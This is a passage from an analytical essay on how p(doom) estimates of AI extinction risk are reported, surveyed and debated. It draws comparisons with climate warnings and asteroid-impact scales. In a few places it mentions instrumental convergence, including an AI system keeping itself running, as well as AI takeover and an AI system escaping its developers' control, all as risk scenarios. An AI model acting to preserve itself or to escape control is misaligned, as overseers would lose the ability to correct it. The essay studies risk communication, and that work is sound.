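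The pattern of moderate figures from famous people and extreme ones from less famous people could arise even if reporters favoured both eminence and extreme figures, so it doesn't show that they care only about eminence. Suppose 1,000 people publish estimates. One hundred are eminent, 100 give an extreme figure, and 10 are in both groups, so extreme figures are equally common among eminent people and everyone else. If the press quotes everyone who is eminent or gives an extreme figure, it will quote 190 people. Extreme figures will come from only 10 of the 100 eminent people but from all 90 of the others.

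In this example, eminent people are no more moderate than the rest, but someone who read only the press would think they were far more moderate. The evidence that reporters didn't simply want high numbers therefore comes mostly from Hinton's two figures and from stories that covered Coxon, Bengio and Christiano without giving a number.

### The missing middle and the missing sceptics

None of the nine stories gave a survey median or a superforecaster's estimate in its headline or opening, and Scribner's odds included neither. The superforecasters' median of 0.38% would have been by far the lowest number in the table.

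Scribner did include a chart from an expert survey by MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland, showing a 21.5% chance of catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities between 2025 and 2030. Catastrophic harm can fall far short of extinction, but a reader could easily take the figure for a p(doom), particularly in an article about how AI could kill us all.

Surveys can make news when they come out. Katja Grace of AI Impacts notes that the report on her 2016 survey was the 16th most discussed paper in the world in 2017. But a survey median is hard to use when the news is about a person, because reporters can't attribute it to one researcher with a named employer who can go on television or reply to Hubinger on X.

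Yann LeCun appeared once in the table, and Scribner mentioned him right after Yampolskiy, as one would expect if Scribner wanted to show both ends of the argument. Academics do the same. The introduction to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* contrasts Yampolskiy's 99% with LeCun's belief that the probability is effectively zero, to show how far apart experts are. So the preference for conflict may well explain lists and explainers, though it doesn't explain the shorter news stories, most of which relied on only one worried insider.

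Reporters also have few low numbers to quote. Scribner reports that LeCun considers any guess about doom a wild one, and both Gold and Shendruk object to putting numbers on the risk. People who think such estimates are meaningless usually won't give one. A reporter who collects numbers will therefore miss many of the strongest sceptics, even without preferring high numbers, but could include them by asking for opinions instead.

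### How the quoted figures compare with surveys

An estimate of 10% is not extreme as a bare percentage. It is twice the 5% median among AI authors in the 2023 survey, but no higher than the 2024 survey's median and well below the 25% median among AI safety leaders. Even Amodei's 25% is within the range of 0% to 70% that covered the middle 90% of AI authors' answers in 2023.

Hubinger's time frame is much more unusual. He put the chance of human extinction within ten years at more than 10%, while the surveys asked about much longer periods. The table converts the surveys' median estimates to ten-year risks, assuming a constant yearly risk.

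| Group | Median answer | Equivalent over ten years | How many times higher 10% is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.38% by 2100 | 0.05% | About 200 |
| AI specialists in the same tournament, 2022 | 3% by 2100 | 0.4% | About 26 |
| AI authors, 2023 | 5% within 100 years | 0.5% | About 20 |
| AI safety and existential-risk leaders, 2026 | 25% before 2100 | 3.8% | About 2.6 |

Many of these people probably don't think the risk is steady over time. Someone who expects superintelligence in five years, and thinks the danger is concentrated around its arrival, would put nearly all the risk in the next decade. If all the AI authors thought that way, their 5% would apply to the next ten years and Hubinger's figure would be only twice as high. The true gap is probably between two and twenty times. It would be wider for extinction alone, since the authors' 5% also covers permanent disempowerment,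 and the safety leaders' 25% also covers causes other than AI.

CBS News left the decade out of its headline, which made Hubinger's estimate sound more ordinary than it was. Reporters who included the deadline gave readers a more extreme but also more accurate claim.

The one figure above 95% does not show that coverage favours extreme estimators. It is one of the nine percentages in the September table (11%), whereas at most 5% of AI authors gave answers above 70%. But if each of nine independent quotations had a 5% chance of being above 70%, the chance of at least one would be 37%.

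### Specialists are more worried

Reporters who write about AI safety interview people who work on it, and those people tend to be more worried than other AI researchers. Coverage can therefore lean towards high estimates even if no one at the newspaper prefers alarming ones.

Severin Field's survey in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* gives some idea of the difference. Field emailed about 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine-learning papers, and 111 took part. About two thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers. They rated their agreement with statements on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

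| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Technical AI researchers should consider catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

(AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that is better at scientific research than the best human scientists.)

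Field also asked how well people knew some ideas from AI safety. One was instrumental convergence, the theory that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same means, such as keeping themselves running. Of all respondents, 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. People who knew more about it were less likely to think that catastrophic risks are overstated. Only 15% of those familiar with scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise AI systems more capable than people, agreed that we can always just turn an AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

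Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research. That is plausible, but the survey can't show it, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety, so the worry could have come first. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and agreeing that the risks are overstated was also weak, at −0.23, so knowledge accounts for only about 5% of the variation in people's answers (0.23² ≈ 0.05).

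Field directly tested the effect of reading by giving people one of four short texts at random. Three warned about technology, and the fourth was a magazine article that didn't mention existential risk. People's opinions hardly changed. But a few minutes of reading is very different from years of work in the field, and only 87 people reached this part of the study.

The comparison between professions is shaky too. The study included only about ten safety researchers, most from the fellowship programme where Field did the study. Worried people may also have been more willing to answer. But the gap between safety researchers and the others is large, and it matches the results of the surveys in which people gave probabilities.

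A reporter who interviews leaders in AI safety instead of typical published AI researchers could expect the usual estimate to be about 25% rather than about 5%, though the surveys behind these figures asked slightly different questions. Whether this makes the coverage misleading depends on which group is right. It is normal to ask specialists about a risk, as reporters do with seismologists and earthquakes, but people may go into AI safety because they already believe the risk is high, while few become seismologists because they are convinced a big earthquake is coming. Readers need to know that the person quoted works on AI safety and that other AI researchers tend to give lower figures.

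A fair test has to compare people within the same profession. If reporters quote safety researchers far more than other academics, but don't favour those who give higher estimates within either group, then they prefer specialists rather than alarming estimates.

### What researchers worry about unprompted

A survey led by University College London seems to show that AI researchers are much less concerned about extinction than the press is. The team asked more than 4,000 researchers in over 90 countries an open-ended question, "What worries you most about AI?" In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam describes sorting thousands of the replies by hand. Only 3.4% of the 3,718 answers mentioned existential risk.

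Malicious use was the most common worry, at 10.6%, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). Hype about AI (5.1%) came up more often than existential risk. Karanam calls the results "a clear corrective to the media hype surrounding existential risk".

The results support that less well than they seem to. Another 4.0% of the answers were about alignment and control, which means keeping AI systems under human control and in line with human values. Allaham and colleagues counted loss of control as an existential risk in their study of world news, so the closest match is the two UCL survey categories combined. Together they make up at most 7.4% of the answers, compared with 7.2% of the articles that reported harms. By this rough measure, the press up to 2024 gave existential risk about as much space as researchers did.

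The measures aren't strictly comparable. The average article mentioned about three harms, while researchers were supposed to name what worried them most, so existential risk could more easily appear in an article than in an answer. Even so, the figures for those years show little sign of great media hype, though coverage in September 2026 may be different.

In the AI Impacts FAQ, Grace has criticised the survey's methods. Only 4% of those invited took part, compared with 15% in her own 2023 survey. According to Grace, the UCL team doesn't seem to have reported trying to reduce or measure the bias this could cause. She also objects that the way they chose whom to invite wasn't transparent, and that they apparently excluded 20% of the completed surveys.

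These are reasonable objections, though Grace runs the rival survey. A low response rate biases a survey only if the people who reply differ from those who don't, and with 96% of people missing, the two groups could differ a lot. The direction of any bias is also unclear, since both the very worried and those annoyed by the hype might have been eager to reply.

Even a perfect version of the survey wouldn't contradict Grace's, because naming a main worry is different from giving a probability. Suppose every AI researcher thinks there is a 5% chance of extinction and a 95% chance that criminals will use AI for fraud. They might all name fraud as their main worry, and the median p(doom) would still be 5%. Similarly, most homeowners probably wouldn't name fire as their main worry about their house, but they still buy insurance against it.

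The open question has the advantage of not prompting respondents to think about extinction. The UCL results are the better source for a reporter who wants to know what AI researchers think about, but finding out whether 10% is an unusual estimate requires a survey that asks for estimates.

### A study that could settle it

To find out whether coverage favours extreme estimators, researchers would have to start with a known pool of people rather than those who appear in the news. They could ask several thousand AI researchers, safety specialists, executives and forecasters to estimate the risk of the same outcome, over the same period and under the same conditions. The answers couldn't be anonymous, because the researchers would next have to search a year's news for each person by name, including the many who never appeared.

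They would also need to record each person's professional standing, whether they worked at a leading AI company, and how good their media contacts were. Contacts could matter a great deal. Ryazanov and colleagues mention a study of 3,098 articles about AI, more than 200 of which were written by one journalist, Cade Metz. People he knows have an advantage in getting coverage, whatever their p(doom). Having a book to promote or a good press officer would also help.

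A simple model of the expected number of stories about each person, y, would be

log y = a + bL + cL² + dS + eI + fM

S is the person's standing, I is 1 for insiders at AI companies and 0 for everyone else, and M measures media contacts. L is the log odds of the person's estimate, ln(p/(1 − p)), minus the log odds of the median estimate. If the median is 5%, then L is 0 for someone who says 5%, about 5.9 for someone who says 95%, and about −5.9 for someone who says 0.015%.

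If reporters prefer high numbers, b will be clearly above zero. If they prefer conflict, c will be above zero, and people at both ends will get more coverage than those in the middle. If they care only about who is speaking, b and c will be close to zero, and d or e will be large. For example, with b at 0.2 and c at zero, someone who says 95% would get about three times as much coverage as an equally prominent person who says 5%. With e at 2, working at a leading AI company would multiply a person's coverage by about seven.

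People who refuse to give a number would have to stay in the pool as a separate group, because leaving them out would remove many of the sceptics. Answers of exactly 0% or 100% have infinite log odds, so the researchers would need to replace them with values such as 0.01% and 99.99%, and check that the choice didn't affect the result.

Researchers should collect the estimates privately, before the year of coverage they are studying begins. Otherwise they couldn't tell whether a high estimate had brought someone fame or fame had encouraged a higher estimate. They should also count stories that quote the person without the estimate, because reporters may be drawn to someone's reputation for gloom and never print the figure.

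The pool would have to be large because extreme estimates are rare. If the answers resembled those of AI authors in 2023, a pool of 300 people would include at most about 15 with estimates above 70%, and several of those might never appear in the news. The researchers could invite more people with very high and very low estimates, as long as they corrected for it afterwards. If the year included another month like September 2026, they would need to repeat the analysis without that month, because one person like Coxon could get more coverage than the rest of the pool combined.

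## How authors and researchers respond to the demand for a number

Anyone who publicly warns that AI could wipe out humanity can expect to be asked how likely that is. In September 2026 reporters quoted some insiders who gave moderate figures and others who gave none, so a well-placed researcher doesn't need an extreme number to be quoted.

### One number, a range or several steps

The simplest response is to give a single number. Evan Hubinger wrote "more than 10%" in a post that takes a few seconds to read, and he included an outcome, a deadline and the word "personally". Geoffrey Hinton has given several numbers but claims little confidence in them. In *The problem with P(doom)*, the economist Tim Harford (2026) quotes Hinton telling the BBC that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate".

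A single number doesn't show how firmly someone holds it. A person who has studied AI for years and one who heard about the danger yesterday could both say 10%, but new evidence should move the second person much further. A range can show the difference. When Kauk put the extinction question to AI language models, each gave a best estimate and a 90% confidence range. Letting the models reason for as long as possible barely changed their best estimates, but it raised the top of the range by 2.7 percentage points compared with medium reasoning.

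Toby Ord published his one in six with a range, an outcome and a time horizon, but most people remember only the number.

Dates have the same problem. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote *AI 2027*, a detailed story about how superhuman AI might arrive, partly because they found most claims about the future "frustratingly vague". Many readers took the title as a firm prediction. In November 2025 the authors added a note that 2027 had been their most likely single year, and that their median estimates were somewhat later. A forecaster who gives 2027 a 20% chance, and every other year less, can still think the event will probably come after 2027.

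Authors can also split the question into steps, which shows where a number comes from. Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, did this for a catastrophe caused by out-of-control AI and got about 1.6%. But Bates mainly argues that a single average misleads when the probabilities of the steps are extremely uncertain.

Suppose that a disaster requires three things to happen, and that each has either a 10% or a 90% chance, but nobody can tell which. The average for each step is 50%, so the overall risk is 12.5%. In one of the eight possible combinations, all three steps have a 90% chance and the risk is 73%. In the other seven, the risk is about 8% or less.

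Bates prefers to show the whole spread and thinks the true risk is more likely than not to be below 3%. The spread is more informative than an average, but that doesn't make the average wrong. In the example, someone who has to act before learning which case is real still faces a 12.5% chance of disaster.

Splitting an estimate into steps can also make it too low. Six steps with an 80% chance each multiply to only 26%, and people easily forget that one step may make the next more likely, or that a disaster could happen in a way that isn't on the list.

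### Declining to give a number

In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) says he is "far too uncertain" to argue for any particular level of risk. Instead, he works through the arguments in layers, starting with the objections that first occur to people, then the usual replies, then the replies to those. He hopes that people who dismiss the danger for a first-layer reason will at least learn that there is an answer to it.

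Gowers points out that if mathematicians could reduce the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million. This holds whether the risk starts at 2% or 50%, so a person can have a good reason to work on the problem without estimating p(doom).

Groups can also decline to give a number. The statement on extinction risk that AI scientists and executives signed in 2023 contained no probability, and instead compared the danger with pandemics and nuclear war. A comparison is as easy to quote as a number and doesn't look like a measurement. But when a source declines to give a figure, a reporter who wants one will call someone else.

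### Forecasts that people can check sooner

Some researchers forecast smaller or nearer events. Harford describes what he calls the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project involving the psychologist Philip Tetlock. In it, AI models estimate the chance that AI will cause disasters of various sizes, from the loss of a thousand lives or a billion pounds to the death of a tenth of humanity. Harford likes the idea because people can observe the smaller losses and may learn something from them about the larger ones. He reports that the models put the chance of AI killing roughly a billion people at less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050. They put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause at 8.5% by 2050.

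The project is actually called the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives its forecast for 2050 as 6%. The institute updates the forecasts weekly (*Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)*, 2026), so Harford may have seen a different figure. But his 8.5% matches the launch figures, which makes a slip more likely.

| A catastrophe that kills at least 10% of people | AI models (AIRO), 10 September 2026 | Human experts, May–June 2026 |
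|---|---|---|
| Caused by AI, within 12 months | 0.01% | – |
| Caused by AI, by 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% |
| Caused by AI, by 2050 | 6% | 2% |
| Caused by AI, by 2100 | 12.3% | 5% |
| From any cause, by 2030 | 1.1% | – |
| From any cause, by 2050 | 8.5% | 4.2% |
| From any cause, by 2100 | 19% | 10% |

AIRO uses four of the most capable AI models. Each one searches the web and submits its probabilities with a short explanation, and the dashboard shows the median of the four. The forecasts don't match especially closely, and for an AI catastrophe by 2050 they ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%.

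Kauk's models gave a median of 10% for extinction or permanent disempowerment, surprisingly close to AIRO's 12.3% for the deaths of a tenth of humanity by 2100. These estimates don't contradict each other because the questions differ: people could lose power permanently without mass deaths, and Kauk set no deadline. Unlike Kauk's models, AIRO's have access to the web, so they could come across published estimates during their research, including AIRO's own.

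AIRO's forecasts of the largest harms are almost as hard to score as any p(doom). Its forecasts of smaller harms are easier to score, and AIRO defines the harms carefully. One threshold is 100,000 deaths or $220 billion of damage. But the forecasts of smaller harms may not be much help in estimating the risk of extinction, because widespread AI fraud and an AI takeover would have very different causes. Fraud could become widespread without a takeover, and a takeover could follow years of little harm.

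Figures with defined outcomes are easier to compare if people read the definitions. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts gave 18 of 24 risks from AI more than a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes by 2030 if organisations carry on as usual. That sounds far more alarming than AIRO's 0.47%, but a catastrophe in this study could mean $100 billion of damage or the collapse of democratic norms.

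Even the Forecasting Research Institute, at the start of its announcement of AIRO, misreported Dario Amodei's 25% estimate as an estimate of human extinction. In the Axios report it links to, he spoke only of things going "really, really badly".

People can check forecasts of AI progress within months. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with actual progress over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. This is a reason to be cautious about the superforecasters' median estimate of 0.38% for extinction, since some of them may have given low estimates partly because they expected AI to improve slowly. It doesn't show that the company leaders are right about extinction.

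### Whether to publish figures at all

One argument for publishing a number is that vague words can hide large disagreements. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* compared the estimates of 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Both groups could have agreed that the risk was "worth taking seriously" without revealing that their estimates differed by a factor of about 170. With the numbers, the organisers could see the difference and look for its causes.

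A number is also easier to challenge than a word like "serious". A critic can ask someone who says 10% why it isn't 1%, or what would change the estimate, whereas someone who only calls the risk "serious" can agree with almost any reply. And if the people building a technology think it has a one in ten chance of killing everyone, the public has good reason to want to know, even if the estimate is poor.

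Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the most detailed case against relying on the numbers, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). An insurer can justify a probability by pointing to thousands of past car accidents, but nothing like extinction by AI has ever happened. Astronomers can use physics to estimate the risk from asteroids, but there is no comparable theory of how AI will develop or how governments will respond. Without past cases or a theory, Narayanan and Kapoor argue, forecasters can only ask people to trust their record on other questions.

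They don't think such a record would help. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability, and another who does the same except that he never goes below 1%, even for a one-in-a-million event. Suppose the two answer different sets of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. For the better forecaster to have a 95% chance of getting the better score, each would have to answer about a trillion questions under the Brier score, or a hundred million under the logarithmic score, another common rule.

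These numbers are so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions. They differ only on the 1% of events whose true probability is below 1%, and luck on the other 99% hides the difference. If both answered the same questions, that luck would cancel out. About 80,000 questions would then be enough under the Brier score, or about 800 if all of them concerned events with less than a 1% chance. Testing people's judgement of small risks is therefore difficult but possible, though skill at judging other rare events may not carry over to forecasts about AI.

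*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply by an employee of the forecasting site Metaculus, defends probabilities because they make it possible to track who predicts AI progress well. Narayanan and Kapoor mostly agree about forecasts of progress, but warn that the questions can be too narrow. In 2024 more than 1,300 forecasters on Metaculus gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040, with parity defined as doing well in graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted the forecast but thought it had little relevance to policy.

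Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is mainly political. They think a government that restricts people's freedom, for instance by banning the open release of AI models, owes them a justification they could reasonably accept, and that a guess isn't one. A reader replied under the essay that the uncertainty applies to both sides. If nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be sure of their own claim that restricting AI development would probably increase it. Their rule that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants the restrictions is defensible for a government, but it doesn't make the risk any smaller.

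Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that numbers communicate well. Their example is Lina Khan, then head of America's Federal Trade Commission, who called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. They would reserve that label for someone whose figure was about a thousand times lower. But the example also supports giving numbers, because if Khan had only called herself an optimist, nobody would have known that she meant 15%.

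Harford doubts whether "the ritual exchange" of estimates starts useful conversations. He describes a mainframe manufacturer that carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power. The forecast might have been perfectly accurate, but the company needed to ask whether customers would want that power in mainframes or in laptops and game consoles. Similarly, a government cannot learn from a p(doom) how a disaster would happen or how to prevent one.

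Critics on the forums where p(doom) first became popular complain that it hides people's reasons. One person might think that superintelligence has only a 12.5% chance of arriving but would then be 80% likely to kill everyone. Another might be certain that it will arrive but think it 10% likely to kill everyone. Both have a p(doom) of 10%, but the first has more reason to try to keep superintelligence from being built, and the second may prefer to work on making it safer. The critics also complain that a bare number makes the future sound fixed, when many people mean the chance of disaster if nothing is done.

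Defenders of asking for a number reply that it is only meant to open the conversation. When Max Tegmark and Dean Ball debated on Doom Debates, Tegmark put his p(doom) above 90% and Ball put his below 0.1%. These estimates didn't settle anything, but they helped explain why the two wanted such different policies.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Narayanan and Kapoor want forecasters to explain the method and evidence behind each forecast, not to stop publishing, and they praise the 2022 tournament for doing this. Their arguments are much stronger against treating a p(doom) as a measurement than against publishing it as an opinion.

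### Effective and honest

Climate scientists faced a similar choice decades ago. In 1989 one of them, Stephen Schneider, told Discover magazine that scientists are ethically bound to include all their doubts and caveats, but also want to make the world better, which requires public support and therefore media coverage. He said this pushes them to offer "scary scenarios" and say little about their doubts. He called this a "double ethical bind" and said each scientist had to find the right balance between being effective and being honest, which he hoped meant being both.

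Critics often left out the last sentence. In March 1996 the economist Julian Simon went further in APS News, the newsletter of the American Physical Society, quoting Schneider as saying "Scientists should consider stretching the truth", which Schneider had never said. Schneider replied in the same newsletter with the full quotation and explained that he had been criticising soundbites, not recommending exaggeration.

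The quotation is uncomfortable even in full, because Schneider did say that "we have to" offer the scary scenarios. But he ended by asking for both effectiveness and honesty, and someone who reads only the part about scary scenarios would think he had chosen effectiveness.

Schneider suggested using metaphors that convey both urgency and uncertainty. Ord's comparison with Russian roulette does this fairly well, since everyone knows that the gun usually doesn't fire. The question mark that Martin Rees wanted in his title did too. Schneider also recommended writing at several lengths, from short articles to books, so that anyone who hears the soundbite can look up the caveats. He urged scientists to make clear which of their probabilities are subjective and what they are based on.

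Hubinger partly followed the last piece of advice in his post. He marked the figure as his own opinion by writing "I personally think", but he didn't explain what it was based on.

### Whether extinction talk distracts from present harms

A common objection to publicising extinction estimates is that they draw attention away from harm AI is already doing. A 2023 editorial in *Nature*, which *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes, told people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Shendruk makes the same objection to p(doom), and points to a database of more than 1,600 incidents in which AI allegedly caused harm or nearly did. In one, scammers used fake videos of Canada's prime minister to cheat an 86-year-old woman out of nearly $1 million.

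*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the objection into steps. In one version, extinction talk increases hype and investment, which then distract people from present harms. Each step could fail. The success of ChatGPT explains the investment more simply, and it may have caused the worry about extinction as well. It is also not obvious that more investment makes people care less about fraud or bias.

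Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested how headlines about AI affect ordinary people. Their three online experiments in 2024 had 10,800 participants, 1,500 of them British and the rest American. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read five about present harms or five about benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that only the content would differ. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

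The extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the first experiment, people who had read the headlines rated AI as slightly more capable of causing such harms. In every group of the third and largest experiment, people thought present harms were more likely than existential ones.

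The only sign of distraction came in the second experiment, where people who read the extinction headlines thought present harms would matter less, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi adjusted for the number of hypotheses they were testing. In the third experiment, the difference went slightly the other way and could easily have been chance.

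The experiments are good evidence that a few extinction headlines don't make people stop caring about bias or job losses. They are weaker evidence about the effect of months of coverage, since participants answered soon after reading. Rating scales also let people say they are very worried about everything at once, whereas a newspaper has one front page and a parliament has limited time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, similarly says that the results count against the idea that individuals are distracted, but leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Extinction talk could still draw these away from other subjects.

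### How astronomers changed their warnings

Astronomers have had to learn to announce a small chance of catastrophe. On 11 March 1998 Brian Marsden of Harvard issued a notice about 1997 XF11, an asteroid about a mile wide that might pass very close to Earth in 2028. Chapman (1998) explains in *The Asteroid Impact Scare of Mid-March 1998* that an asteroid of that size could kill hundreds of millions or even billions of people. Marsden knew that journalists subscribed to these notices, so he also prepared a sheet for the press. He wrote that the chance of a collision was small but "not entirely out of the question". According to *Time*, the story made front pages around the world.

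The alarm lasted about a day. Columbia University's *Run for your lives! (Uh, never mind.)* describes how a team at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory found an eight-year-old image of the asteroid in its archive. Astronomers used it to calculate the orbit much more precisely, which showed that the asteroid would miss Earth by about 600,000 miles.

David Helfand, a Columbia astronomer, thought that nobody had done anything wrong scientifically, which seems too generous. According to a press release reproduced on the *Asteroid 1997 XF11 home page*, two of the laboratory's astronomers had calculated that the chance of an impact was zero before anyone found the old image. A second opinion on the data Marsden already had could therefore have prevented the scare.

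Astronomers changed their practice, as *Asteroid Far-Miss Moves Astronomers to Rethink System* reported at the time. The International Astronomical Union began offering specialist reviews of worrying predictions within 72 hours, before their authors announced them. In 1999 it also adopted the Torino scale, which rates newly discovered objects from 0 to 10 by the chance of a collision and the damage it would do. Richard Binzel of MIT had been working on the idea with colleagues and science journalists, according to The Planetary Society's *Astronomers Revise Torino Scale Asteroid Advisory System*.

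The Torino Scale itself caused some alarm because it described objects at levels 2 to 4 as "meriting concern". Binzel told MIT News that frightening people was "the opposite of what was intended". In 2005 astronomers changed the phrase to "meriting attention by astronomers" without changing the calculations. In the description of level 1, the public can now read that new observations will very probably move the object to level 0 (The Planetary Society, *The Torino Scale*).

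In late January 2025, NASA's estimate of the chance that the asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit the Earth in December 2032 passed 1%, and the asteroid reached level 3 on the Torino scale. The estimate peaked at 3.1% on 18 February, a record for an object of that size. News outlets reported each rise, often calling the asteroid a "city killer". Within a week of the peak, the estimate had fallen to 0.004%.

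An asteroid's odds of hitting the Earth often rise before they collapse. Suppose astronomers know only that an asteroid will cross a strip of space a million kilometres long, and that the Earth, which is about 12,700 kilometres wide, lies somewhere in that strip. If every crossing point is equally likely, the chance of a hit is about 1.3%. Better observations shorten the strip to 400,000 kilometres. If the Earth is still inside it, the chance is now 3.2%, although nothing about the asteroid has changed. Then another observation shortens the strip so that it no longer includes the Earth, and the chance drops to zero. If the odds are right, about 97 in 100 asteroids that reach 3.2% will miss.

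Later observations can correct the estimated odds of an asteroid impact because the asteroid is already on a definite path and astronomers agree on the physics used to calculate that path from new images. An estimate of extinction from AI depends on inventions that nobody has made yet and on what companies and governments decide to do. The estimate may itself affect those decisions, since a frightening one could lead governments to act and reduce the danger. Astronomers can avoid this problem by assuming that nobody deflects the asteroid. There is no equivalent assumption for AI, because it exists only if people build it, and its builders work on controlling it partly to make it more useful.

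Researchers have tried to identify in advance which observations should change people's minds about AI risk. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters and produced 75 questions whose answers would bear on the risk. Someone who gives a p(doom) could make it easier to check by saying beforehand how the answer to such a question would change it. Suppose a person whose estimate is 10% sees a 20% chance that an AI system will escape its developers' control by 2030, and would raise the estimate to 30% if one did. To be consistent, that person must lower it to 5% if no system escapes, because 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5% = 10%. In 2031 anyone could check whether the estimate had moved as promised. They still couldn't check whether 30% and 5% were the right numbers, because AI has no equivalent of the laws of motion from which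 to calculate how far the estimate should move.
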